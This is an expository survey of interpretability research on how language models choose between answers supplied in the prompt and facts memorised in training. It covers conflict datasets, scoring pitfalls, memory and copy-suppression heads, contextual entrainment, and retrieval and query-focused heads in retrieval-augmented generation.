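# How language models choose between the text in front of them and the facts they have memorized

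## Two sources for one answer, and how the choice is studied

A large language model given the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" can answer either London, which the prompt supplies, or Warsaw, which it learned from many examples in training. Researchers call the text in the prompt the context. They call the facts a model can state without it parametric knowledge, or memory, because these facts are stored in the model's parameters (the weights that training adjusts). A context-memory conflict occurs when the context supports one answer and memory supports another. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) distinguishes this from intra-memory conflict, in which contradictory versions of a fact in the training data make the model's answers unstable.

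This choice matters in practice mostly because of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and places them in the prompt so that the model can answer from material newer or more specific than its training data. RAG fails if the model answers from memory instead. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 answered "Jack Dorsey" although the retrieved passage supported someone else. The opposite failure occurs when someone plants false text in a document and the model repeats it. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a network, look for the components that determine which of the two answers the model gives, and several groups have used their findings to push models towards one source. It is still unclear whether such control can make a model's reliance on supplied documents dependable.

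### From prompt to answer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. At each token position it keeps a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector and overwrites nothing. This running sum is the residual stream. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, write the update at layer $l$ and position $t$ as

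$$x_t^{(l)} = x_t^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its feed-forward layer.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and computes a weighted sum of the value vectors at those positions. A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a high weight. At the last position of the Poland prompt, one head may attend to "London" and copy it forward, while another attends to "Poland" and moves information about the country that earlier layers have added there. The 1.4-billion-parameter model in Pythia, a family of open models often used in this research, has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in total.

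The feed-forward layer (also called the FFN or MLP) processes each position independently. Many researchers treat it as the main store of factual knowledge, though Augenstein suggests that attention weights may also hold an important part.

After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream at the final position with a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result of each comparison (a dot product) is a score, the logit $z$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

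$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The ratio of London's probability to Warsaw's depends only on the difference between their logits. If London's logit is higher by 2, London is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as Warsaw.

The final residual stream is a sum, so this logit difference also splits into a share for each component, apart from a rescaling step before the final comparison that most studies treat as fixed. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023), the source of the Poland prompt, calculated that share for every head. A context head raises the score of the answer in the prompt, and a memory head raises the score of the memorized answer.

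### Building a conflict test

The researcher begins a conflict test by giving the model an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of France is", with no other context, and checking that it continues with "Paris". Without this step, if the model rarely answers from memory when the context conflicts with the fact, the researcher can't tell whether it followed the context over a fact it had memorized or had never memorized the fact.

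Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran the check on 31 models and found that the second explanation accounts for some striking results. Without context, the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters and the whole GPT-2 family recalled no book authors, so the fact that they almost never answered from memory in the conflict tests was poor evidence of careful reading. Capitals and official languages made a fairer test, since models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85 per cent of them. The results also depend on how recall is scored. When a model had only to rank the true answer above a random false one, even the small models scored 50 per cent or more, which Fouilhé and colleagues take as a sign that they do store something. Random guessing would also score about 50 per cent, so scores near that level are weak support.

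Studies filter their questions differently. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original, unaltered passage. A model can pass this check by reading the answer in the passage, without having memorized it. However, they had trained their models on a collection of such questions, so the models had at least seen the answers to the test items that came from the training set.

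The second step is to add a passage that contradicts the fact. Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to get 62,992 prompts like the Poland example. Each is a terse substitution, a single statement in which one name replaces another. Li and colleagues used the same form ("Lebron James plays the sport of tennis. Lebron James plays the sport of"), but they also tested coherent false passages of about 120 tokens. The one about James describes his dominance of tennis, his prizes and his devotion to the game.

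For Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, Li and colleagues report an average accuracy on the true answer of 78.1 per cent with no context, 11.3 per cent after the terse statement and 0.2 per cent after the coherent passage. Coherence may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy after the passage, because the passage also repeats the false answer several times and ends with an explicit question. The phrasing of the question alone can greatly affect whether a model relies on the context or on what it has memorized.

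Any text placed before a question may affect the answer, so a good test needs controls. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) uses seven versions of a question about the capital of Germany. One has no context, another supplies the true answer, a third gives the capital of France, and a fourth claims that Germany's capital is Munich. The other three start with irrelevant text: a short sentence about computers, an encyclopedia paragraph of roughly 100 tokens, or a single random word. If accuracy drops as much after the encyclopedia paragraph as after the claim about Munich, the contradiction is not the cause of the drop.

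All these conflicts are artificial. Augenstein's group compared synthetic tests with DRUID, a dataset of real claims and the documents that a search returns for them. They found that outright conflicts are rare in retrieved text and that synthetic data exaggerates their influence. The Poland prompt may still reveal a real mechanism, but the rate at which a model outputs "London" does not indicate how often a deployed system will ignore or repeat a document.

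### The main datasets

Six datasets recur in the literature.

- CounterFact, which Kevin Meng and colleagues released in 2022 for work on editing facts inside models, pairs each true statement with a false alternative of the same kind.
- NQ-Swap applies the method of Longpre and colleagues to Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with Wikipedia passages. A program replaces every mention of the answer with another name of the same type, so that the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. The human graders' reading of the passage matched the intended answer in 82 per cent of swapped examples, against 91 per cent of the originals.
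- MacNoise is a further question-answering set with contradicting evidence. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, use it next to NQ-Swap.
- ParaConflict is the name that Fouilhé and colleagues use for the data of Li and colleagues. It covers six relations, among them capitals, athletes' sports and company founders, and has a clean, a terse and a coherent version of each item.
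- ConFiQA, by Bi and colleagues, consists of three sets of 6,000 questions. The first asks for a single fact that the passage has altered. The other two need a chain of two to four facts, with one altered fact in the chain or with all of them altered.
- FaithEval comes from Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, and has about 4,900 items. In 2,400 the context lacks the answer, in 1,500 the documents disagree with each other, and in 1,000 the context contradicts common knowledge. Only the last group sets context against memory.

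### Counting the answers

Each answer in a conflict test falls into one of three groups: it follows the context, it follows memory, or it follows neither. Longpre and colleagues condensed the first two into a memorization ratio, the number of memory answers divided by the number of memory and context answers together. The "neither" group drops out of the calculation. An invented count of 100 questions, before and after some change to a model, shows the danger:

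| | Context | Memory | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| After | 30 | 3 | 67 | 9% |

The model now gives the answer in the passage half as often as before, and two thirds of its output is something else. Someone looking only at the ratio would conclude that the model now relies far less on its memory.

On the ConFiQA set in which every fact in the chain is false, Bi and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave the memorized answer in 30.3 per cent of its responses and the context answer in 1.6 per cent, so about 68 per cent matched neither. The ratio they report, 94.8 per cent, leaves out those responses and so suggests that the model answers almost entirely from memory. The questions may partly explain why so many responses match neither answer. One asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore held citizenship.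 The passage says he was American and falsely names Željko Komšić as the US president, so the context answer is Komšić, while the memorized answer is Charles III. A model that took the citizenship from the passage and the president from memory would answer Joe Biden, which counts for neither source.

Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the "neither" answers that followed ordinary name swaps. In 19 of them, the model had produced something found nowhere in the passage, and in 7 it had picked an unrelated phrase from the passage. Another 8 were variants of one of the two expected answers that the strict string match had missed, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". The "neither" answers therefore include both real failures and scoring errors, but a sample of 40 gives only a rough idea of the proportions.

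Some scoring methods cannot count answers that match neither the context nor the memorized fact. Fouilhé and colleagues scored the same prompts in two ways, by letting the model write up to ten tokens and searching the text for either expected city, and by comparing the probabilities of the two cities directly. Across models, the two methods agreed closely on the rate of memory answers (a correlation of about 0.98) but less well on the rate of context answers (about 0.73), mainly because models that write freely sometimes name a third city. Yu and colleagues chose capitals partly to limit this problem, and their models produced one of the two expected cities at least 80 per cent of the time. It is safest to report the shares of context and memory answers separately, as Zhao and colleagues do with an exact-match score for each.

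### Faithfulness and truth

Context faithfulness is the degree to which an answer follows the supplied context, whether or not that context is true. For the Poland prompt, the faithful answer is "London", even though the correct answer is "Warsaw". Ming and colleagues similarly distinguish factual hallucinations, which depart from established knowledge, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the context. In their counterfactual items, a model scores a point for agreeing that wood is magnetic if the passage supports it.

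Two recent benchmarks refine the definition of faithfulness. *GRACE* (2026) applies it to every step of a model's written reasoning. A step is faithful if the supplied references support or logically imply each of its claims. A step can accurately reflect the model's internal reasoning and still fail this test. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs a sufficient context with one that lacks a necessary passage. A faithful model answers from the first and abstains on the second, so a correct answer from memory counts as an error when the documents do not contain it.

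Whether a model should use its context or its memory depends on the case. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ends before the 2026 football World Cup final. It has Argentina as champions in its memory, and a prompt that reports Spain's victory should override that. If a planted document makes a false claim, however, the model should keep to what it has memorized. Li and colleagues evaluate both situations. On six datasets they treat the context as misleading and award points for the true answer, while on the others they treat it as reliable and award points for following it. A higher score therefore indicates more use of memory on those six datasets and more use of context on the others. An intervention that pushes a model towards its context makes it more faithful to false documents as well as true ones, because the intervention does not check whether the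 document is true.

### What each kind of experiment can establish

Tracing follows the two candidate answers through the network without changing anything. The per-head shares that Yu and colleagues calculated are one form of tracing. Another is the logit lens, which applies the final vocabulary comparison to the residual stream after each layer, as if the model stopped there. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to find that the two cities separate clearly only in the second half of the network. Both methods show where a preference becomes readable, but not which components the answer depends on, because a head also affects the outcome through later layers that use its output, and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added.

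A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Zhao and colleagues gave a model the same questions with passages that either agreed with or contradicted its memorized facts, recorded activations at the last position, and trained a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on fresh examples, the activations carry information that correlates with the conflict, but the model may not use that information. The probe may also have learned some other difference between the groups, such as the oddness of a passage with a swapped name, so the controls described above are useful here too. A correlation is enough to flag answers that depart from the context, as long as it holds on new material.

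Ablation tests for causes by setting a component's output to zero, or to its average over many prompts, and measuring the change in the probability of London or Warsaw. If Warsaw becomes less probable when one head is ablated, that head contributed to the answer Warsaw on that prompt. In patching, which is more selective, the researcher runs the model once on the bare question and once on the question with the false statement, then copies one activation from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from London to Warsaw, the copied activation caused the difference between the two runs.

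Causal results of this kind may not hold for other prompts. Li and colleagues, for example, found heads that promote the context answer when the conflict is terse and suppress it when the conflict is coherent. Zeroing a component can also put the network into a state that no ordinary text produces. Other components may compensate for the loss, so a small effect does not prove that the component was unused.

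Steering changes the activations to move the answer, usually by adding a fixed vector to the residual stream during generation. Zhao and colleagues build their edit from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If more answers follow the context after the edit, then changing those features can control the choice, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses them to choose. Many different vectors will change an answer if they are large enough, and the edited activations may lie outside the range the model reaches without steering.

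Other studies vary the model. Comparing a model before and after further training can tie a change in behaviour to that training. But training also changes which facts the model can recall, so the rates before and after are comparable only if the researcher uses the same test questions for both. Reproductions repeat an experiment on other models, prompts and facts. They add no new kind of causal evidence, but most mechanistic findings about context and memory started from one or two small models and a single template, and repeating the experiments is the only way to show how far those findings extend.

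## Tracing how recall and copying build the answer

In the Poland prompt, a model can answer Warsaw by recalling a fact about the country, or London by copying a word from the text. Researchers first explained recall and copying separately, using prompts without a conflict. Later studies traced both in a single prompt and measured how much each part of the network contributes to each answer.

### Recalling a stored fact

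The standard account of recall comes from two studies. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues, who released CounterFact, introduced a form of patching called causal tracing. They added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, such as Poland, so that the model could no longer complete the sentence correctly. They then restored activations from a run without the noise, a few at a time. In GPT-2, restoring feed-forward layers in the middle of the network often brought back the right answer, which suggested that these layers store the fact.

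Mor Geva and colleagues traced the later steps in 2023. Early feed-forward layers add attributes of the subject to its residual stream, so the position of "Poland" comes to hold information about the country's language, continent and capital. Attention heads in later layers select the attribute that completes the prompt and move it to the last position.

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, measured this process at the last position. They asked Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a 36-layer model, questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" and recorded the residual stream after each layer. They estimated how strongly it pointed to the right continent, and separately found a direction that distinguishes a question about Kenya from one about China. This direction identified the country correctly from the first layer onwards, but deleting it weakened the answer no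 more than random changes of the same size did until layer 28. Information can therefore be readable many layers before the answer depends on it. The residual stream came to favour the right continent gradually, on 70 per cent of questions at layer 21, 97 per cent at layer 28 and all of them at layer 33.

The evidence that the country direction guides recall is weaker. Deleting it at layer 32 had no clear effect on the continent information at layer 36, so Wei and colleagues' preregistered test did not fully pass. The model still preferred the right continent on all 96 questions after the deletion, but reversing the direction changed 15 answers. In a related test on three models, the layers at which such a direction mattered differed between models, and Llama had no sustained range of such layers. Deleting the continent information damaged the answer in all three models, through to the last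 layers.

### One stored fact or several

A model may use different parameters to recall the same fact, depending on how the question is asked. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through 105 copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at successive points in its training. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If every format drew on the same stored fact, a model that had learned the fact in one format should also produce it in any other format it could already handle. In 47.9 per cent of the 1,031 testable cases, the model had not done so by the expected point. The rate for a 32-billion-parameter version was 50.3 per cent.

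They then searched other models for small sets of attention heads and feed-forward neurons that the model needs for one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the sets for countries' official languages cut accuracy in the target format by 29 to 89 per cent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 per cent. But the search penalized any set that affected other formats, so it would have missed components that all formats share. Some of the components are therefore specific to a format, but a common store may still exist.

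A component that carries the memorized answer in a completion test may therefore matter less when a user asks an open question. Written reasoning can also reduce its importance. On facts about landmarks, removing the format-specific components from Gemma-2-9B cut accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned first. Elhelo and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the model using components tied to other formats when it reasons.

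### Copying with induction heads

Catherine Olsson and colleagues described the best-known copying mechanism in 2022. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the score of B. The induction head relies on a second head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before. The induction head then attends to the position whose preceding token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

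Induction does not depend on meaning. A model that has read a random string such as "Category 40 ids node struction" predicts "struction" when "Category 40 ids node" appears again. In "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is", the repeated wording leads the induction head to "London". The original Poland prompt ends with a question and "A:", and has no such match at that point, but the model creates one if it starts its answer by repeating "The capital of Poland is".

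### Splitting the score among components

Direct logit attribution calculates a component's share of the logit difference from its output at the last position, $o_c$, and the vocabulary vectors of the two cities, $u$:

$$\Delta_c = o_c \cdot (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

A positive value favours London and a negative one favours Warsaw. Suppose that only four components matter in the Poland prompt, with these invented contributions:

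| Component | London's logit | Warsaw's logit | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, layer 12 | +0.5 | +2.3 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Head B, layer 15 | +3.0 | +0.4 | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| Feed-forward layer 18 | +1.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Head C, layer 20 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
| Sum | +4.0 | +3.4 | +0.6 | |

London's final logit is 0.6 higher than Warsaw's, so London is $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8, times as probable. The logit lens shows the running total instead of the separate contributions. It would show Warsaw ahead after layer 12 and London ahead after layer 15. It is least reliable in early layers, where it applies the final vocabulary vectors to a residual stream that most of the network has not yet processed.

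Heads A and C both count as memory heads because each shifts the difference in scores towards Warsaw. Head A does this by adding to Warsaw's score, while head C does it mostly by subtracting from London's. The difference column doesn't show this distinction, which is important for interpreting the experiments below.

### World capitals in Pythia and GPT-2

Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city appears in the Pile, the public collection of 210 million documents used to train the Pythia models. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models answered with its real capital. The models were also less likely to repeat a false capital from the prompt when that city was common in the Pile. For example, they were less likely to repeat Beijing as the capital of another country than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. As model size increased to 2.8 billion parameters,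 the largest tested, the models gave more memorized answers, first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones. However, the prompts covered every country, so part of the effect of frequency and size may reflect capitals that the smaller models never learned.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers took 100 prompts that a model answered from context and 100 that it answered from memory, and calculated $\Delta_c$ for every head. In Pythia-1.4b, the strongest memory head was head 7 of layer 15, and the strongest context head was in layer 19. They then multiplied the value vectors of one head at a time by a constant. The best constant for the memory head was −0.7, which reverses the head's contribution.

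With this change, context answers on the full set of prompts rose from 26 to 86.2 per cent (the abstract gives 88), and memory answers fell from 43 to 4 per cent. Roughly a third of the gain of about 60 points in context answers came from answers that had matched neither city. Those had made up 31 per cent of the total, although Yu and colleagues elsewhere put the figure at 20 per cent or less. The effect of frequency also disappeared.

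Pushing the model towards memory was harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of answers from memory only to 50 per cent. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough, because the facts are in the feed-forward layers.

The memory head is also narrow. The main directions in which it can write correspond mostly to geographic words in the vocabulary. On CounterFact, which covers many other subjects, applying the same constant to the same head reduced both context and memory answers and produced more invalid ones, so the head can't serve as a general switch between context and memory.

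### The competition in CounterFact

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, selected 10,000 items from the broader dataset, CounterFact, all with one-token answers that the model gets right without context. They built prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They mainly studied GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) and repeated the analysis on Pythia-6.9B. The prompt strongly favours copying, because its repeated wording gives an induction head an exact match and "Redefine" could be read as an instruction to accept the new claim. GPT-2 small scored the false answer above the true one in 96 per cent of cases, and Pythia did so in about 70 per cent.

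With the logit lens, Ortu and colleagues found the true answer at the position of the subject ("iPhone") in early layers, as the recall account predicts. At the subject in the prompt's second sentence, the first feed-forward layer roughly doubled the true answer's average logit, from 0.9 to 1.93. The false answer was most readable at its own position in the prompt. At the last position, both answers' logits rose from below 1 to around 15 across the network's layers, and the false answer's logit began to exceed the true answer's after the fifth layer.

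Attention contributed more to this gap than the feed-forward layers did, and a few heads accounted for most of it. In layer 9, two heads supplied 65 per cent of the push towards the false answer. Head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11 supplied about 70 per cent of the whole network's push towards the true answer.

Those two heads attended to the false answer and lowered its logit by 1.13 and 1.05 respectively, more than any other head in the network. Heads that recall a fact would have attended mainly to the subject instead. The two heads also contributed less to the true answer than the average for their layers, so they resemble head C in the example above.

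The researchers then multiplied each of these heads' attention weight on the false answer by five. This raised the share of cases in which the true answer scored higher from 4 to 50 per cent. In Pythia, the same change to three heads raised the figure from 30 to 50 per cent. Ablating the two GPT-2 heads reduced that model's figure from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. Multiplying the weights changes only two of the 33,264 attention values that GPT-2 computes, which is good evidence that these heads can influence the outcome.

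It is weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because the multiplication can raise an attention weight above one, which no ordinary prompt would do. The researchers also chose the multiplier from four candidates because it gave the most true answers. The 50 per cent figure can include cases where a third word scored higher than both answers.

### Recalling facts or suppressing copies

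Callum McDougall and colleagues had already explained the same two GPT-2 heads differently in *Copy Suppression* (2023). When earlier layers raise the score of a token that is already in the prompt, these heads attend to that token and lower its score. This process doesn't depend on any stored facts about iPhones, including which company made them.

On this reading, the heads favour the true answer in the CounterFact test only because every copied answer there is false. If the prompt stated that Apple developed the iPhone, they should lower Apple's score too. Amplifying them in a RAG system would make the model less likely to repeat its documents, whether right or wrong. Ortu and colleagues largely agree, concluding that the largest contribution to the true answer comes from suppressing the false one. They suggest that suppression may be easier for a model to learn. But their prompts contain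 only false statements, so the experiments don't test how the heads treat a true one.

It is less clear which kind of head Yu and colleagues found in Pythia. Reversing the head would favour London whether it had been adding to Warsaw's score or subtracting from London's. The geographic vocabulary doesn't show which, because the singular value decomposition behind it identifies directions without fixing their sign. A head that writes along a direction associated with cities could be raising or lowering their scores.

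### Every word in the prompt gains weight

A model may also favour London simply because the word is in the prompt. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They tested GPT-2 XL and four of Meta's Llama models on questions from LRE, a dataset of simple relations. For example, before asking about the colour inside a mango, they stated that bananas are white inside, stated that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, or gave only the random word "Promotion". In every setting, the word from the context became more probable. Its probability typically started between 0.00001 and 0.001 and rose by a factor of 10 to 100.

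Unlike induction, entrainment does not need the preceding tokens to recur. It also depends partly on meaning, since false statements raised the scores of the words in them more than true statements did. However, the false statements were not about the subject of the question, so they did not contradict the fact the model had to recall. For example, the statement that Germany's capital is Moscow came before a question about Nigeria.

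Niu and colleagues attached a trainable on-off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and searched for the smallest set that causes the effect. For capitals, they found 36 heads. Switching these off lowered the distracting city's average rank in the vocabulary from about 38th to about 1,290th, close to its rank without any context. For other relations, they found different sets of 30 to 110 heads. The researchers take this as evidence against assigning a head a fixed role, such as context head or memory head, across all tasks.

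Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found more overlap between the sets of heads for different relations. In six models, 2 to 4 per cent of heads appeared in the sets for at least half of 16 relations. Switching off this shared group cut the effect by nearly half on average, while switching off the heads specific to each relation removed almost all of it.

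Their experiments also include a real conflict and a useful control for it. Before a question about which country Tokyo is in, the context contained either a true statement about another city ("Paris is part of France") or a false one about Tokyo ("Tokyo is part of France"). Accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Model | No context | True, other subject | False, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
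| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

The base version of Llama lost 57 points after the false statement and 35 after a true statement that contradicted nothing. The base version of Gemma lost more after the true statement than after the false one. The versions trained further to follow instructions lost far less after the true statement, so the contradiction explains most of the drop in those versions of Llama and Mistral. These scores don't distinguish between answers copied from the context and other errors.

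Across 20 models of different sizes, larger ones were generally less prone to repeat a sentence from the prompt. Including an opinion statement in the context made each of its tokens about 50 times as probable in the smallest Qwen3 model and about 29 times as probable in the 32-billion-parameter one. For false statements about the subject of the question, however, the effect grew slightly with size. This increase seems to contradict the finding of Yu and colleagues that larger models rely more on memory, but they counted answers, while Liu and Chu measured the increase over the probability without context. A larger model may give "Tokyo is part of France" a lower probability without context, which leaves more room for an increase even if the model still answers Japan.

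## Attention heads that copy from the prompt

The prompts about capitals and iPhones are one or two sentences long, so a head has few words to choose from. A RAG prompt may contain thousands of tokens, and only a handful may hold the answer. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for "retrieval heads", which find those tokens and copy them into the output.

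### The needle test and the retrieval score

Wu and colleagues used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester plants one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One needle is about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, and the tester asks for the best thing to do in San Francisco.

While the model writes its answer, the researchers record which prompt token each head attends to most strongly. A head scores a hit if that token lies inside the needle and is the same as the token the model is generating. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens for which head $h$ scores a hit, the retrieval score is

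$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the planted answer is "under the red flower pot", and each word is one token:

| Token generated | Head A attends most to | Head B attends most to |
|---|---|---|
| under | under | first token of the prompt |
| the | the | first token of the prompt |
| red | red | red |
| flower | pot | first token of the prompt |
| pot | pot | first token of the prompt |
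| Score | 4/5 = 0.8 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

Head B often attends to the first token of the prompt, as many heads do when they have nothing to retrieve. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Only the token that receives the most attention counts, so if head B gave 45 per cent of its attention to the sink and 40 per cent to "flower", it would get no credit for that step.

The score measures where a head attends, not what it does with the token. An induction head would also score hits once the answer begins to repeat the needle's wording. So would a head that suppresses the token it attends to, like the two GPT-2 heads that Ortu and colleagues studied, as long as the model still produced the token. Researchers have to remove a high-scoring head to find out whether the model needs it.

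### Few heads, present before tuning

Wu and colleagues tested four families of open models (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5), including versions trained further for longer prompts or for chat. They gave each model about 600 needle tests, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths. Only 3 to 6 per cent of heads had an average score above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45 to 73 per cent never copied a needle token. The threshold is low, since a head need only copy about one needle token in ten to pass it. A few heads were much more consistent, including 12 in the long-context version of Llama-2-7B that copied at least one token in every test.

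The base models already had these heads. Head scores in a base model and its tuned versions correlated above 0.8, so later training mostly kept the same heads in use. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, but the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the correlation would be low even if all four families had learned the same mechanism.

Wu and colleagues then masked heads, starting with the highest scorers. Once they had masked 50, or about 5 per cent of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on a new set of needle tests. Masking the same number of random heads did much less damage. As they masked more heads, the model went from giving part of the needle, such as the sandwich without the park, to inventing a fluent answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

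The remaining tests used one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The test of extractive question answering, in which the answer is a phrase in the supplied text, used questions that GPT-4 wrote about recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2 per cent in one condition and 23.1 per cent in another. Masking random heads had no significant effect. These drops are smaller than those on the needle test, so answering realistic questions about a document may depend less on literal copying.

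Masking retrieval heads also hurt chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. Wu and colleagues tested this on MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (maths word problems) and MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts). When the model had to answer immediately, masking retrieval heads or other heads made little difference. They attribute this to the model answering from memory, which fits MMLU better than GSM8K, where the numbers appear only in the prompt. If a model solves few GSM8K problems without written steps, it also has little accuracy to lose.

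### Selecting text without copying it

A model that paraphrases a document, or combines two facts from it, may rely on heads that never score a hit. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured attention while the model reads the question, before it writes anything. For a question $q$ and the set $D^*$ of passages that contain the relevant information, a head's score is the average attention that the question's tokens give to those passages:

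$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{d \in D^*} \sum_{t_q \in q} \sum_{t_d \in d} A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$$

Here $A_h^{t_q \to t_d}$ is the attention weight from a question token to a passage token. The method requires labels for the relevant passages but not the answers. Seventy examples from LongMemEval, a test of questions about long chat histories, were enough to rank the heads.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 retrieval heads. Masking the query-focused set made the model fail almost completely on the needle test, while masking the retrieval heads did much less harm, even though the researchers had used that test to select them. Copying may depend on other heads first finding the right passage, but Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand why these heads work.

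They also used the attention of 16 heads to rank passages by relevance. The table gives the percentage of relevant passages that reached the top of the ranking on LongMemEval:

| Heads used for ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Retrieval heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| Query-focused heads, chosen on needle tests | 83.4 | 79.7 |
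| Query-focused heads, chosen on LongMemEval | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The new scoring rule produced most of the gain over retrieval heads for Qwen and about half of it for Llama. The more realistic examples produced the rest. *AttnComp* (2025) similarly found heads in the middle layers of three models that attend noticeably more to relevant evidence, and *DySCO* (2026) uses query-focused heads in a decoding method.

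A model can find the right passage and still use it badly. On a test of claims about whole books, the query-focused heads of a 3-billion-parameter Llama ranked 94.6 per cent of the relevant chapters in the top five, close to the 98.2 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter version. When each model then judged the claims using the five chapters its heads had ranked highest, the smaller model scored 24.4 and the larger one 74.1.

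### Attention to the right document

In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured attention during generation, as Wu and colleagues did, but counted all the attention a head gives to the relevant document. Each prompt contained 20 documents, one of which held the answer. They called the highest-scoring heads contextual heads. Unlike a "context head", a contextual head is defined only by where it attends and need not raise the score of the context answer.

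In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, only 5 of the top 20 contextual heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. Most of the strong contextual heads were in layers 8 to 18 of 28. On questions the model answered correctly, the top contextual head gave 29 per cent of its attention to the relevant document and at most 12.5 per cent to any other. On questions the model got wrong only after the researchers added the other 19 documents, the head gave 10.6 per cent to the relevant document and 20.2 per cent to the strongest distractor.

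To test whether this attention affects the answer, Zhu and colleagues increased the attention that the top 20 contextual heads gave to the relevant document. Accuracy rose from 59 to 91.6 per cent, above the 84.7 per cent the model reached with that document alone. When they reduced the attention instead, accuracy fell to 32 per cent, close to the 27.6 per cent it reached with only the irrelevant documents. A milder increase, applied to fewer than 20 random heads, improved accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

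This intervention needs a label for the relevant document, which a working RAG system doesn't have. The researchers trained two vectors for each head, one added to its keys and one to its queries, to make the head attend more to relevant documents without a label. Using these "focus directions" in the top 20 heads raised accuracy from 59.4 to 67.1 per cent, a much smaller gain than the intervention with labels gave. Most of the extra attention came from the attention sink, not from the irrelevant documents. When the vectors were applied at about three times the best strength, accuracy fell to 45.8 per cent.

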